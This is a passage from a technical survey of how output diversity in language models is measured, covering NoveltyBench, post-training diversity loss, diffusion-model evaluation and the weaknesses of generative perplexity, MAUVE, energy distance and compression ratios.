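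The number of groups ignores quality. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a utility score. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability $p$, called patience, which they set to 0.8. If the user could see up to $k$ answers, and $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, then

$$\text{utility} = \sum_{i \text{ new}} w_i u_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad w_i = \frac{p^{i-1}}{1 + p + \cdots + p^{k-1}}$$

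The sum covers only answers from groups the user hasn't seen yet. The denominator makes the weights $w_i$ of all $k$ answers add up to 1. For three answers, the weights are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26.

Suppose one model gives the same answer three times, and its quality is 8. Only the first counts, so the utility is 0.41 × 8, or 3.28. Another model gives three different answers, each with a quality of 2. All three count, but the utility is 2.00, which is lower than the first model's.

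The order reverses at eight answers or more. With ten, the first answer's weight is only 0.224, so the repeated answer scores 1.79, while ten different answers with a quality of 2 still score 2.00. Patience has a similar effect. With a patience of 0, only the first answer matters and the score is an ordinary quality grade.

If Wang and colleagues used the 1-to-10 scale, as assumed earlier, their tuned Llama model is more useful than their base model under the formula's model of a user, even though the base model is more than three times as diverse. The base model's utility could not exceed its average quality of 1.28, even if all ten of its answers were different. The tuned model's first answer alone contributes 0.224 × 7.62, or 1.71.

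### Results for 20 models

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, all of them tuned to follow instructions. These are six of the results:

| Model | Groups among ten answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

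Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, had the most groups but ranked 15th of 20 on utility because many of its answers were poor. Gemma-2-2B, also very small, had the highest utility. Poor quality therefore explains some, but not all, of the small models' extra variety.

Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. They all worked or studied at the same university, so their answers probably varied less than the general public's would, but they still varied more than most models' answers. The models gave more varied answers when their earlier answers were kept in the conversation and they were asked for a different one. The benchmark's main scores therefore measure the variety of answers that separate users get when they each ask once, not the full range a model can produce.

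On NoveltyBench, larger models generally produced fewer groups than smaller ones in the same family. Shypula and colleagues found the opposite for effective diversity, with larger models scoring higher on both programs (d = 0.26) and stories (d = 0.53). Their formula for stories multiplies two quality grades, which favors larger models, while NoveltyBench gives no credit for a repeated answer, however good. When Zhang and colleagues lowered NoveltyBench's patience parameter to 0, larger models scored higher there too.

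Shypula and colleagues also argue that small models are more efficient because they produce more distinct programs per parameter. This comparison favors small models because the counting score can't exceed 1, however large the model. A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 times as many as one with 500 million, so if the small model scores above 1/140, the large one can't match its score per parameter.

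### Diversity and general ability

In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) compared scores on two diversity benchmarks with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. NoveltyBench's utility score correlated with MMLU-Pro at −0.32, and Hivemind's score correlated at −0.59. Hivemind also uses open-ended questions from conversations with ChatGPT, but it scores only the average embedding distance between a model's answers and doesn't check their quality.

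More capable models therefore tend to give more similar answers. The correlation may be weaker for NoveltyBench because its utility score takes quality into account and some of the weaker models' variety is unusable. But the two benchmarks differ in their prompts and in which models have published scores, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of quality. Squaring the correlations shows that MMLU-Pro scores account for about 10% of the variation in NoveltyBench utility and 35% in Hivemind scores. All the models were instruction-tuned, so neither correlation measures the effect of tuning a base model.

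A smaller experiment by Schapiro and colleagues compares base and tuned models. They gave five base models and their instruction-tuned versions a psychological test 40 times each. The task is to name ten nouns as different from one another as possible, and the score is the average embedding distance between them.

| Models | Average test score | Different words across 40 responses |
|---|---|---|
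| Base | 77.4 | 296 |
| Instruction-tuned | 81.4 | 97 |

After tuning, the words within each list were further apart, but the model gave much the same list each time. GPT-5.4, which had the highest test score of all the models Schapiro and colleagues tested, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40, even at a temperature of 2. Tuning would therefore appear to increase variety if each response were scored separately, but to reduce it greatly if the responses were compared with each other.

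Quality is unlikely to explain this loss. A noun is a valid answer whether or not the model has used it before, so the base models' 296 words can't be dismissed as errors, as crashing programs can. Some of those words may have been unsuitable, but the tuned models' higher scores come from only four points of extra distance.

### Where the variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through each stage of training. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers also released the intermediate versions. The Think version learned to write out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct version to answer directly. A third group, RL-Zero, was trained from the base model with reinforcement learning but no SFT or DPO.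 Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, and the researchers measured the average embedding distance between the answers.

| Version | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

(The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity.)

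Most of the loss of diversity came in SFT, before any preference training. The Think version lost far more at that stage than the Instruct version. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is because Think's example answers came from only two other models, while Instruct learned from a broader mix. The training data also differed in other ways, so the number of sources may not be the whole explanation. The developers started Instruct's SFT from Think's SFT model, and Instruct regained a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. The later stages brought both versions to nearly the same level of diversity.

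Attributing the whole loss to preference tuning is therefore misleading, at least for Olmo 3. A study that compares only the base model with the finished one can't show which training stage caused the loss.

Karouzos and colleagues also calculated diversity twice, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones, to separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. In an invented example, tuning reduces the diversity of all answers from 0.30 to 0.12, a drop of 0.18, and the diversity of correct answers from 0.20 to 0.11, a drop of 0.09. The second drop is half the first, so half of the loss is real narrowing and the rest comes from removing wrong answers.

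The actual share varied greatly by task:

| Task | Share of the loss that was real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The claim that tuning only removes mistakes is nearly right for HumanEval but mostly wrong for IFEval. The HumanEval result depends on the measure of difference. The Think version's correct programs had similar structures, even though the embedding distance showed little narrowing. A distance based on general-purpose text embeddings may not capture differences in how programs solve the same problem.

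This method only works when answers are clearly right or wrong, so Karouzos and colleagues could not apply it to stories. On prompts from WritingPrompts, the average distance between stories fell from 0.54 for the base model to about 0.20 for both Think and Instruct. A model judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. That shows a large gain in quality, but a story can lose to a better one and still be worth reading, so the win rate doesn't show how many of the base model's stories would fail a validity test, or how varied the rest would be.

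A word-based score would not have detected the loss, because tuned models seem to describe similar events in more varied language. For the Think version's stories, length-corrected distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance in meaning fell. Shypula and colleagues also found that tuning made the wording of their stories more varied but reduced the variety of content.

RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, so they were no better. Its developers had not rewarded it for creative writing, and the training had changed little about its stories, so the variety was easy to keep.

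All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The lower setting probably kept the base model from producing some of its stranger outputs. At 1.0, the measured loss might have been larger, and errors might have made up more of it.

### Using both models at once

Adding a base model's extra variety to a tuned model's output is useful only if some of that variety is not error. Wang and colleagues tested a way to add it with BACo, a system that runs a base model and its tuned version together and chooses which one generates each word.

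In one version of BACo, the base model writes the next word when its most probable next token has a probability below a set threshold, because many continuations are then plausible. Otherwise the tuned model writes it. When asked to suggest a summer destination in the United States, a tuned model often names the same place. With BACo, the base model can choose the place, where many answers are acceptable, and the tuned model can write most of the sentence around it. Another rule assigns function words such as "and" and "if" to the tuned model to keep the style consistent.

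With a higher threshold, the base model generates more of the words. Wang and colleagues could therefore plot a curve of diversity against quality for each method instead of comparing systems at a single setting. They did this for 22 pairings of a diversity score with a quality score, on short answers, dialogue and stories. The best version of BACo beat the strongest alternative by 21.3% on diversity and quality combined. The alternatives included changing the temperature, rewording the prompt and pooling answers from the two models. Human raters also favored BACo.

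This is good evidence that some of the base model's variety is usable, because added errors would have lowered quality. It doesn't show how much, since the tuned model still writes part of every answer and may repair the base model's poor choices. The experiments covered two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger base models follow prompts better. Shypula and colleagues scored the quality of stories from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model at 56 out of 100, compared with 32 for the smaller one, so the larger model may have more usable variety to lose.

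## Generation without a prompt: diffusion language models and perplexity

Some generators receive no prompt and write a sentence or a page from scratch. Researchers use this setting mainly to compare ways of building generators. Because there is no prompt to follow, fidelity here means how closely the outputs as a whole resemble a reference corpus, such as news articles or web pages. A generator can fail by writing text unlike anything in the corpus, or by covering only a small part of what the corpus contains. Scoring outputs one at a time can detect only the first failure.

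### Sentence generators, 2018 to 2020

In the late 2010s researchers proposed many generative adversarial networks (GANs) for text, which, like SeqGAN, learn by trying to fool a classifier. Most early papers reported only BLEU against a whole corpus, which a generator can score well on by repeating one good sentence. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with artificial data whose true probabilities are known. On a quality score where lower is better, the best published GAN got 6.91, while an ordinary language model got 4.58 at a temperature of 0.001, at which it keeps producing the same sequence.

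Adding Self-BLEU exposes the repetition, but then one system often wins on BLEU and another on Self-BLEU. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled from each system at many temperatures and drew a curve of BLEU against Self-BLEU. These are some of their results for news sentences, using runs of up to five words:

| Source | BLEU | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
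| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary language model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

LeakGAN beats SeqGAN on BLEU and loses to it on Self-BLEU, so these two scores don't show which is better. But the ordinary language model beats LeakGAN on both, and its quality-diversity curve is better than every GAN's. Caccia and colleagues also found that a generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as GAN training began. Lowering the temperature of an ordinary model would therefore have produced much of the apparent gain in quality.

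The curves became a standard way to compare generators. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (Nadeem, Cho and colleagues, 2020) used them to compare top-k, top-p and temperature sampling on one model. At equal diversity, the three methods had nearly equal quality by BLEU and human ratings. Changing the method mostly moved the model along the same curve. *ColdGANs* (2020) still used BLEU and Self-BLEU curves to compare GANs with ordinary training.

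The curves rely on BLEU, which is a weak measure of quality. When Caccia and colleagues adjusted their language model's temperature until its BLEU matched that of real sentences, its output was often incoherent. To get good sentences consistently, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU was twice the human level. Matching the human value is sensible for many scores, but it doesn't work for BLEU. The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. In *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), a new GAN did slightly better than an ordinary language model on a distance between embeddings, but the ordinary model appeared more diverse on another pair of scores.

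An alternative to two scores is one score that compares the outputs with the corpus in both directions. Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019), in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, proposed MS-Jaccard. For each n-gram $g$, let $C(g)$ be how often it occurs per sentence. Then

$$\text{score}_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(C_{\text{outputs}}(g),\, C_{\text{corpus}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g \max\big(C_{\text{outputs}}(g),\, C_{\text{corpus}}(g)\big)}$$

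and MS-Jaccard is the geometric mean of these scores over several values of n. Suppose the corpus is "the dog ran" and "a cat sat", and the generator writes "the dog ran" twice. Its BLEU is perfect. For single words, each of "the", "dog" and "ran" occurs once per output but 0.5 times per corpus sentence, and the other three words never occur in the outputs. The score is 1.5/4.5, or 0.33.

On photo captions, a GAN called RankGAN scored higher than an ordinary language model on BLEU (0.57 against 0.51, with runs of up to four words) but lower on MS-Jaccard (0.22 against 0.32). Its Self-BLEU was also worse, which suggests that its higher BLEU came from repeating common wording.

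### What human ratings and perplexity miss

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, explain why two more trusted measures, human ratings and perplexity, also fail on their own. Human raters judge quality, so a model passes if it copies sentences from its training data. Perplexity on held-out text is high for such a model, because the model gives new sentences almost no probability, but it rises very little when a model sometimes writes rubbish.

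That penalty is weak. If a perfect model is changed to write gibberish half the time, the probability of each real sentence falls by half at most. For a sentence of 20 tokens, perplexity then rises by a factor of at most $2^{1/20}$, or about 3.5%. Perplexity can also penalize a model far too heavily. If a perfect model loses the ability to write just one sentence in the test set, its perplexity becomes infinite.

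Researchers often calculated perplexity for a model sampled at random but asked people to rate text from beam search, which returns only highly probable sentences. They could then present the model as both varied and fluent, although no single way of running it produced text that was both.

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed an alternative, HUSE, which Holtzman and colleagues later applied to GPT-2. HUSE is twice the error rate of a classifier that separates human from machine text, so a score of 1 means the two are indistinguishable. The best possible classifier needs only each text's probability in human writing and its probability under the model. HUSE takes the model probability directly from the model and uses people's ratings of how typical the text is in place of the human probability. On Reddit comments, the average rating correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the comment's actual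 frequency.

Computing HUSE without the model's probability gives a score for quality alone, and the difference between that score and HUSE measures lost diversity. In a test on headlines, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the quality score from 0.58 to 0.92, but the diversity score fell from 0.95 to 0.34 and HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26. Someone looking only at human ratings would have seen a large improvement.

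HUSE needs the probability that a model gives to each text. For a newer kind of generator, nobody can calculate it exactly.

### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model writes one token after another, while a diffusion language model starts with a full-length text of meaningless content and improves many positions at once. In the masked kind, every token is hidden at first. At each step the network predicts the hidden tokens, and the program fills in some of them. The continuous kind starts from random numbers, refines them over many steps and then converts them into tokens. A text of 1,024 tokens might need only 64 steps, which could make generation much faster.

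Filling in several tokens at the same step is faster, but the program chooses each one independently, so they may not fit together. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) gives the example of a two-word city name filled in at one step, which can come out as "New Angeles".

A masked model can reach the same text by filling in its tokens in many orders. The text's exact probability is a sum over all these orders, whose number grows exponentially with the text's length. Researchers can calculate bounds on the probability, but some models' bounds are much looser than others', so comparing models by their bounds is unfair. Researchers usually report generative perplexity instead, typically with GPT-2 Large as the scoring model.

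### Why repetition lowers generative perplexity

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, trace the flaw to the formula. Let $G(x)$ be the probability that the generator writes the text $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the probability that the scoring model gives it. If every text has $L$ tokens, generative perplexity is $\exp(H_\times/L)$, where

$$H_\times(G,R) = -\sum_x G(x)\log R(x)$$

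Writing $-\log R(x)$ as $-\log G(x) + \log\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}$ splits this into two parts:

$$H_\times(G,R) = H(G) + D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$$

$H(G)$ is the entropy of the generator's outputs. Because no prompt accounts for any of their variety, the entropy includes all of it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the generator departs from the scoring model and is zero only when they are identical. A generator can therefore lower its generative perplexity either by matching the scoring model more closely or by producing less varied text.

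Ordinary perplexity on held-out text splits in a similar way, but its entropy term is the entropy of the held-out text. That term is the same for every model, so it can't favor a repetitive one.

Suppose only three texts exist and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In bits:

| Generator | $H(G)$ | KL divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes all three equally often | 1.585 | 0.082 | 1.667 |
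| Matches the scoring model exactly | 1.500 | 0 | 1.500 |
| Always writes the most probable text | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The repetitive generator's departure from the scoring model adds 1 bit to its log perplexity, but its lower entropy subtracts 1.5 bits. More generally, no generator can have a lower generative perplexity than one that always writes the scoring model's most probable text. A perfect imitation of the scoring model has a higher one unless that model assigns all texts the same probability.

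Subtracting $H(G)$ would remove the reward for repetition, but a benchmark has far too few outputs to estimate $H(G)$. In a collection of 1,024 long texts, usually no two are identical. A simple estimate of the entropy is then $\log 1{,}024$, whether the generator can write a few hundred thousand texts or many billions.

Repetitive text gets a low generative perplexity, so many researchers also report unigram entropy, which is the entropy of the token frequencies within one output, averaged over all outputs. With natural logarithms, a text that uses 100 different tokens equally often scores $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. A text that just repeats "the" scores zero, but the metric doesn't detect whether a model generates the same text every time.

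### Four generators that need no training

To show how easily both scores can mislead, Franca and Tong built four generators from simple counts of tokens and phrases in a corpus:

- Top-k draws every token independently from the k most common tokens, in proportion to their frequency.
- Mirror-k writes the first half of a text as Top-k would and then copies it to make the second half.
- Periodic-k lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is long enough.
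- Phrase bank-m joins five-token phrases drawn at random from the m most common.

None of them can write coherent text. Periodic-400 begins ", the. to of and a in that" and produces the same output every time.

Franca and Tong compared 1,024 texts from each with real web pages and with the outputs of trained models. The real pages in the first row are the reference for the last two columns, so their scores there are perfect. Lower is better for generative perplexity, Self-BLEU and energy distance.

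| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 | 0.43 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 | 0.81 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 | 2.39 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 28.60 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 11.19 |
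| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 | 8.67 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 | 84.27 |

Periodic-400 beats Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the usual two scores, generative perplexity and unigram entropy. This is probably because GPT-2 can predict the list once it starts repeating. The first 400 tokens are hard to predict, but the remaining 624 repeat them. Shorter lists do even better. Some had a generative perplexity between 4.73 and 7.14, far below that of real text, and a unigram entropy in the same range as the trained models'.

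Self-BLEU exposes Periodic-400 immediately, since identical outputs get the worst possible score of 1. (Franca and Tong average the overlap between pairs of outputs, so their values aren't comparable with Self-BLEU scores that compare each output with all the others at once.)

Mirror-5000 passes both unigram entropy and Self-BLEU. It copies the first half of each text into the second, which doubles every token's count but leaves the proportions, and so the unigram entropy, unchanged. Self-BLEU measures overlap between outputs, which is hardly greater than between real pages because the program draws a new first half each time. The repetition within each text still improves its generative perplexity, which is better than that of seven of the twelve trained models.

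### A trained model whose outputs converge

These generators are deliberately absurd, and a researcher would reject them after reading a single output. CoBit-M is more worrying because it is a real diffusion model that writes fairly fluent English. As Franca and Tong increased its sampling steps, its generative perplexity improved, but its outputs became more alike and moved further from real text, as measured by energy distance. At 256 steps, its Self-BLEU was 0.545, more than ten times that of real text. It had the best generative perplexity of the twelve trained models but the worst average rank on six measures of resemblance to the corpus.

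A related model, ELF-B, also improved on generative perplexity and worsened on energy distance as its steps increased. Its unigram entropy fell because each text repeated more of its own words. Measuring unigram entropy would therefore have revealed the problem with ELF-B but not with CoBit-M, whose entropy of 5.39 is close to the 5.48 of real text.

### Comparing collections of text

Position-wise entropy is a direct check for outputs that repeat one another. The evaluator lines up all the outputs, calculates the entropy of the tokens at each position, and averages the results. Periodic-400 scores 0 because each position holds the same token in every output.

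The average also gives an upper limit on the generator's entropy:

$$H(G) \le L \cdot H_{\text{pos}}$$

The two sides are equal only if the tokens are independent. Any dependence between positions, whether from grammar or mechanical copying, lowers the true entropy. Mirror-5000 has the same position-wise entropy as a version that doesn't copy, but half the true entropy.

For this reason, position-wise entropy can't fully fix generative perplexity. Dividing generative perplexity by $\exp(H_{\text{pos}})$ removes Periodic-400's advantage, and Franca and Tong suggest this adjustment where an older benchmark still requires generative perplexity. But on the adjusted score, Mirror-5000 beats every trained diffusion model. Shifting a text could also defeat the check. If Periodic-400 began its list at a random point, it would have only 400 possible outputs, yet its position-wise entropy would be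 $\ln 400$, or 5.99.

MAUVE compares the outputs with real text directly. In Franca and Tong's version, GPT-2 Large turns the first 512 tokens of each text into a list of numbers, and a program sorts all the texts, real and generated, into clusters of similar ones. Let $P$ be the shares of real texts in the clusters and $Q$ the shares of generated texts. The program compares both with mixtures $M_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ and plots the points

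$$\left(e^{-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|M_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(P\|M_\lambda)}\right)$$

for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, with $c$ usually set to 5. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

Suppose the real texts are split evenly between two clusters, and all of a generator's texts fall in the first. For $\lambda = 1/2$ the mixture is (0.75, 0.25) and the point is (0.24, 0.49), whereas a perfect match would give (1, 1). The generator scores lower even if each of its texts is excellent, because it produces nothing like the half of the real texts in the second cluster.

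MAUVE scores depend on sample size. Every trained model that Franca and Tong tested scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and one of them, Duo, fell from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew. Scores from papers that used different sample sizes are therefore not comparable.

Energy distance works without clusters. If $X$ and $X'$ are randomly chosen real texts, $Y$ and $Y'$ are randomly chosen outputs, and each text is a list of numbers, then

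$$\text{energy distance} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

The first term measures how far outputs lie from real texts, and the other two subtract the spread within each collection. Suppose one number describes each text, and it is 0 for half of the real texts and 2 for the other half. A generator that always gives 1 is at a distance of 1 from every real text. Two real texts differ by 1 on average and two outputs by 0, so the energy distance is 2 × 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. A generator that gave 0 and 2 equally often would get 2 × 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. Always producing the corpus average therefore gives a worse score than matching the spread of real texts. Franca and Tong describe each text by features such as its use of names and its organization, so their energy distance can detect problems that a comparison of short phrases would miss.

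All four untrained generators score far worse than every trained model on both MAUVE and energy distance. Among the trained models, an ordinary language model scores best on MAUVE, while a diffusion model called LangFlow scores best on energy distance.

### The recommended scores and their limits

Franca and Tong recommend two groups of scores. The first measures the quality of individual texts. A language model compares pairs of outputs, and its choices produce a chess-style rating. Researchers should report this rating with unigram entropy and position-wise entropy, because a judge of individual texts can't detect a generator that repeats itself.

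The second group measures resemblance to the corpus with MAUVE, energy distance and two other comparisons. One compares GPT-2's internal responses to each collection. The other fits one data compressor to real text and another to the outputs, then measures how many extra bits each needs to encode the other's text. This method needs no embeddings, but it considers at most two and a half characters of context, so it tests spelling and common letter sequences rather than coherence.

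The results of the second group depend heavily on the text encoder, the network that turns a text into numbers. Franca and Tong tried four distances with each of five encoders. With the encoder fixed, the four distances ranked the generators almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.97, so four scores that share an encoder provide little more evidence than one. Changing the encoder moved one model, ELF-M, from second place to ninth.

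The ranking also depends on which language model judges the texts. Three of the four judges ranked every untrained generator below all the trained ones. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, gave no winner in 93% of comparisons, usually because it rated both texts bad. It ranked Top-64, which produces strings of random common words, above most trained models.

Nine people also compared short passages from the twelve trained models and from real pages, making 300 usable choices. They saw only the first 35 words of each text. At that length they rated passages from two diffusion models, ELF-M and Plaid, above real writing, so the test is weak evidence of whether a whole page makes sense. Each source appeared in only 41 to 49 comparisons, so small differences are unreliable.

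The human ratings correlated at 0.67 with those of Nvidia's Nemotron, the judge that Franca and Tong prefer. Franca and Tong cite this as support for using such judges instead of generative perplexity. But their published scores give almost the same correlation, 0.66, between the human ratings and generative perplexity. Most of the disagreement between those two measures comes from CoBit-M, which has the best generative perplexity but ranks ninth of twelve in the human ratings. Among ordinary trained models, generative perplexity is a reasonable guide to the fluency of a short passage. The reasons to replace it are that it misjudges models that repeat themselves and that it is easy to cheat.

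### Judging outputs in groups

Amin and colleagues (September 2026) prove that adding a second score for individual outputs can't solve the problem. If two such scores, such as perplexity and unigram entropy, are plotted against each other, each possible text is a point, and a generator's average scores are a weighted average of its points. The best achievable averages lie on the outer edge of the cloud of points, which consists of straight lines between pairs of texts. A generator that produces at most two different texts can therefore match any of these best averages.

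Suppose a benchmark requires an average unigram entropy of at least 5.2. One highly predictable text has an entropy of 5.0 and another has 5.5. A generator that can write only these two texts, and writes the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, averages exactly 5.2 and passes.

Amin and colleagues' solution, GroupEval, gives a language-model judge eight outputs from the same generator at once. The judge grades each for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from breakdowns, and sorts the usable ones into kinds that differ in topic, purpose or structure. Changing only the names in a text doesn't create a new kind. The grades produce a quality score from 0 to 10. If $V$ of the $n$ outputs are usable and a share $p_k$ of those belongs to kind $k$, the diversity score is

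$$10 \cdot \frac{V}{n} \cdot \frac{-\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log n}$$

Eight outputs of the same kind score 0, two kinds with four outputs each score 3.33, and eight different kinds score 10. Four different kinds plus four unusable texts also score 3.33. The formula includes the validity test, so gibberish can't raise the score.

GroupEval was used to compare MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a diffusion model designed to write well in few steps. Across eight combinations of step count and sampling setting, DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than MDLM's under two scoring models. But the judge rated MDLM higher on diversity in all eight cases and higher on quality in seven, with a tie in the eighth. DiDi-Instruct often repeated blocks of sensible sentences, which are easy to predict but can still contain many different words.

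Unigram entropy can also mislead by falling when diversity rises. When Amin and colleagues made MDLM's sampling slightly less random at 16 steps, its unigram entropy fell from 5.79 to 5.35, but its GroupEval diversity rose from 6.00 to 7.57. Some of the original entropy had come from errors, and the change halved the share of unusable outputs, from 13.3% to 6.6%. The usable outputs also covered more subjects.

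Groups of eight are too small to detect milder repetition. A generator that could produce only 100 texts, all good and all of different kinds, would have no repeats in three out of four groups and would average about 9.8 out of 10. Self-BLEU over a thousand outputs would easily detect the copies. The comparison with DiDi-Instruct also used only 40 outputs from each model per setting, and people have not yet checked the judge's sorting on a large scale.

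### How much diffusion models copy

Neither GroupEval nor generative perplexity checks for copying. He, Feng and colleagues measured it in *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (October 2026). They indexed two million documents from the web corpus that supplied the training text for most of the models they tested, and calculated the share of each generator's 13-token runs that also occurred in the index. One of the generators was their own PSF, which uses diffusion to plan a document and then writes its parts in parallel, generating each part one token at a time.

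| Source | 13-token runs found in the index | Distinct-4 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out web text | 2.67% | 0.905 | 0.148 |
| GPT-2 small | 1.38% | 0.810 | 0.270 |
| PSF, standard sampling | 0.54% | 0.803 | 0.301 |
| PSF, sampling for low perplexity | 0.49% | 0.750 | 0.404 |
| BD3-LM (diffusion) | 0.15% | 0.898 | 0.207 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 0.04% | 0.859 | 0.195 |
| ELF-B (diffusion) | 0.04% | 0.801 | 0.292 |

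Every generator's output overlapped less with the training data than the held-out text did. That standard is easy to meet, because held-out web pages overlap heavily with the training data, as they did for Pythia. The true copying rates are probably higher, because the index covers only part of the corpus. The comparison between generators is more informative. The three established diffusion models copied far less than GPT-2 small, and less than an ordinary language model that He and colleagues trained on the same corpus (0.42%).

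Mistakes also lower the overlap rate, since one wrong token breaks a 13-token run. MDLM's generative perplexity in this study was 35.4, more than twice the ordinary model's 15.4, so errors may account for part of its low overlap.

The two PSF rows show the same pattern as CoBit-M, but with smaller changes. The second sampling method lowered generative perplexity from 22.8 to 19.0, and copying hardly changed. But it also made the outputs more alike, raising Self-BLEU from 0.301 to 0.404, and lowered MAUVE from 0.93 to 0.85.

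## Synthetic training data: text length and coverage

Developers now use language models to write training data for other models. Unlike stories and captions, this synthetic data lets researchers test diversity scores without relying on anyone's opinion of the text. They can train a model on each of several datasets and check whether the datasets with higher diversity scores produced more accurate models.

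Before running such a test, the researcher has to deal with text length, which distorts most scores based on counting words.

### Why shorter text looks more varied

The type/token ratio of a text usually falls as the text grows. Here is the count at four points in the sentence "the dog ran to the sea and the dog swam in the sea":

| Words so far | Different words | Type/token ratio |
|---|---|---|
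| 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 13 | 8 | 0.62 |

New words become rarer as a text goes on, so the number of different words grows more slowly than the total. In long texts, it grows roughly as a power of the total, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent is 0.7, a text four times as long has only $4^{0.7} \approx 2.6$ times as many different words, so its ratio of different words to total words is about a third lower.

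A change of prompt can therefore raise the type/token ratio just by shortening the answers. Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, asked language models for video scripts and varied the number of formatting instructions. Llama-3.1-8B's scripts ranged from about 200 to 400 words. The shortest, which came from prompts with about four instructions, had the highest ratio. A researcher who saw only the ratio might conclude that those instructions had made the model more inventive.

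### Compression and length

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends the compression ratio as a fast measure of repetition:

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{size of all the outputs joined together}}{\text{size of the same text after compression}}$$

A compression program such as gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a higher compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) means less variety. The ratio detects repeated phrases of any length and takes far less time to compute than scores that compare outputs in pairs. For a collection of about 50,000 instructions, Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores had estimated running times of 48 to 800 hours.

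A longer text gives a compression program more earlier material to point back to. When six models and people summarized 500 news articles, the compression ratio of the summaries correlated with length at 0.87, and Self-BLEU at 0.24. Even a moving-average type/token ratio, which uses fixed-size windows to avoid this problem, correlated with length at 0.79. Some of this may be real repetition, since StableLM wrote the longest summaries and used "The article also notes that" in 41 of its 500 summaries.

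To separate the two effects, the same study cut all the texts for each article to the length of the shortest one. These are some of the results for a second news collection:

| Source | Average words | Compression ratio, full text | Compression ratio, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 310 | 2.51 | 2.16 |
| Human summaries | 21 | 2.28 | 2.23 |
| StableLM | 109 | 2.75 | 2.34 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
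| FlanT5 | 21 | 2.67 | 2.49 |

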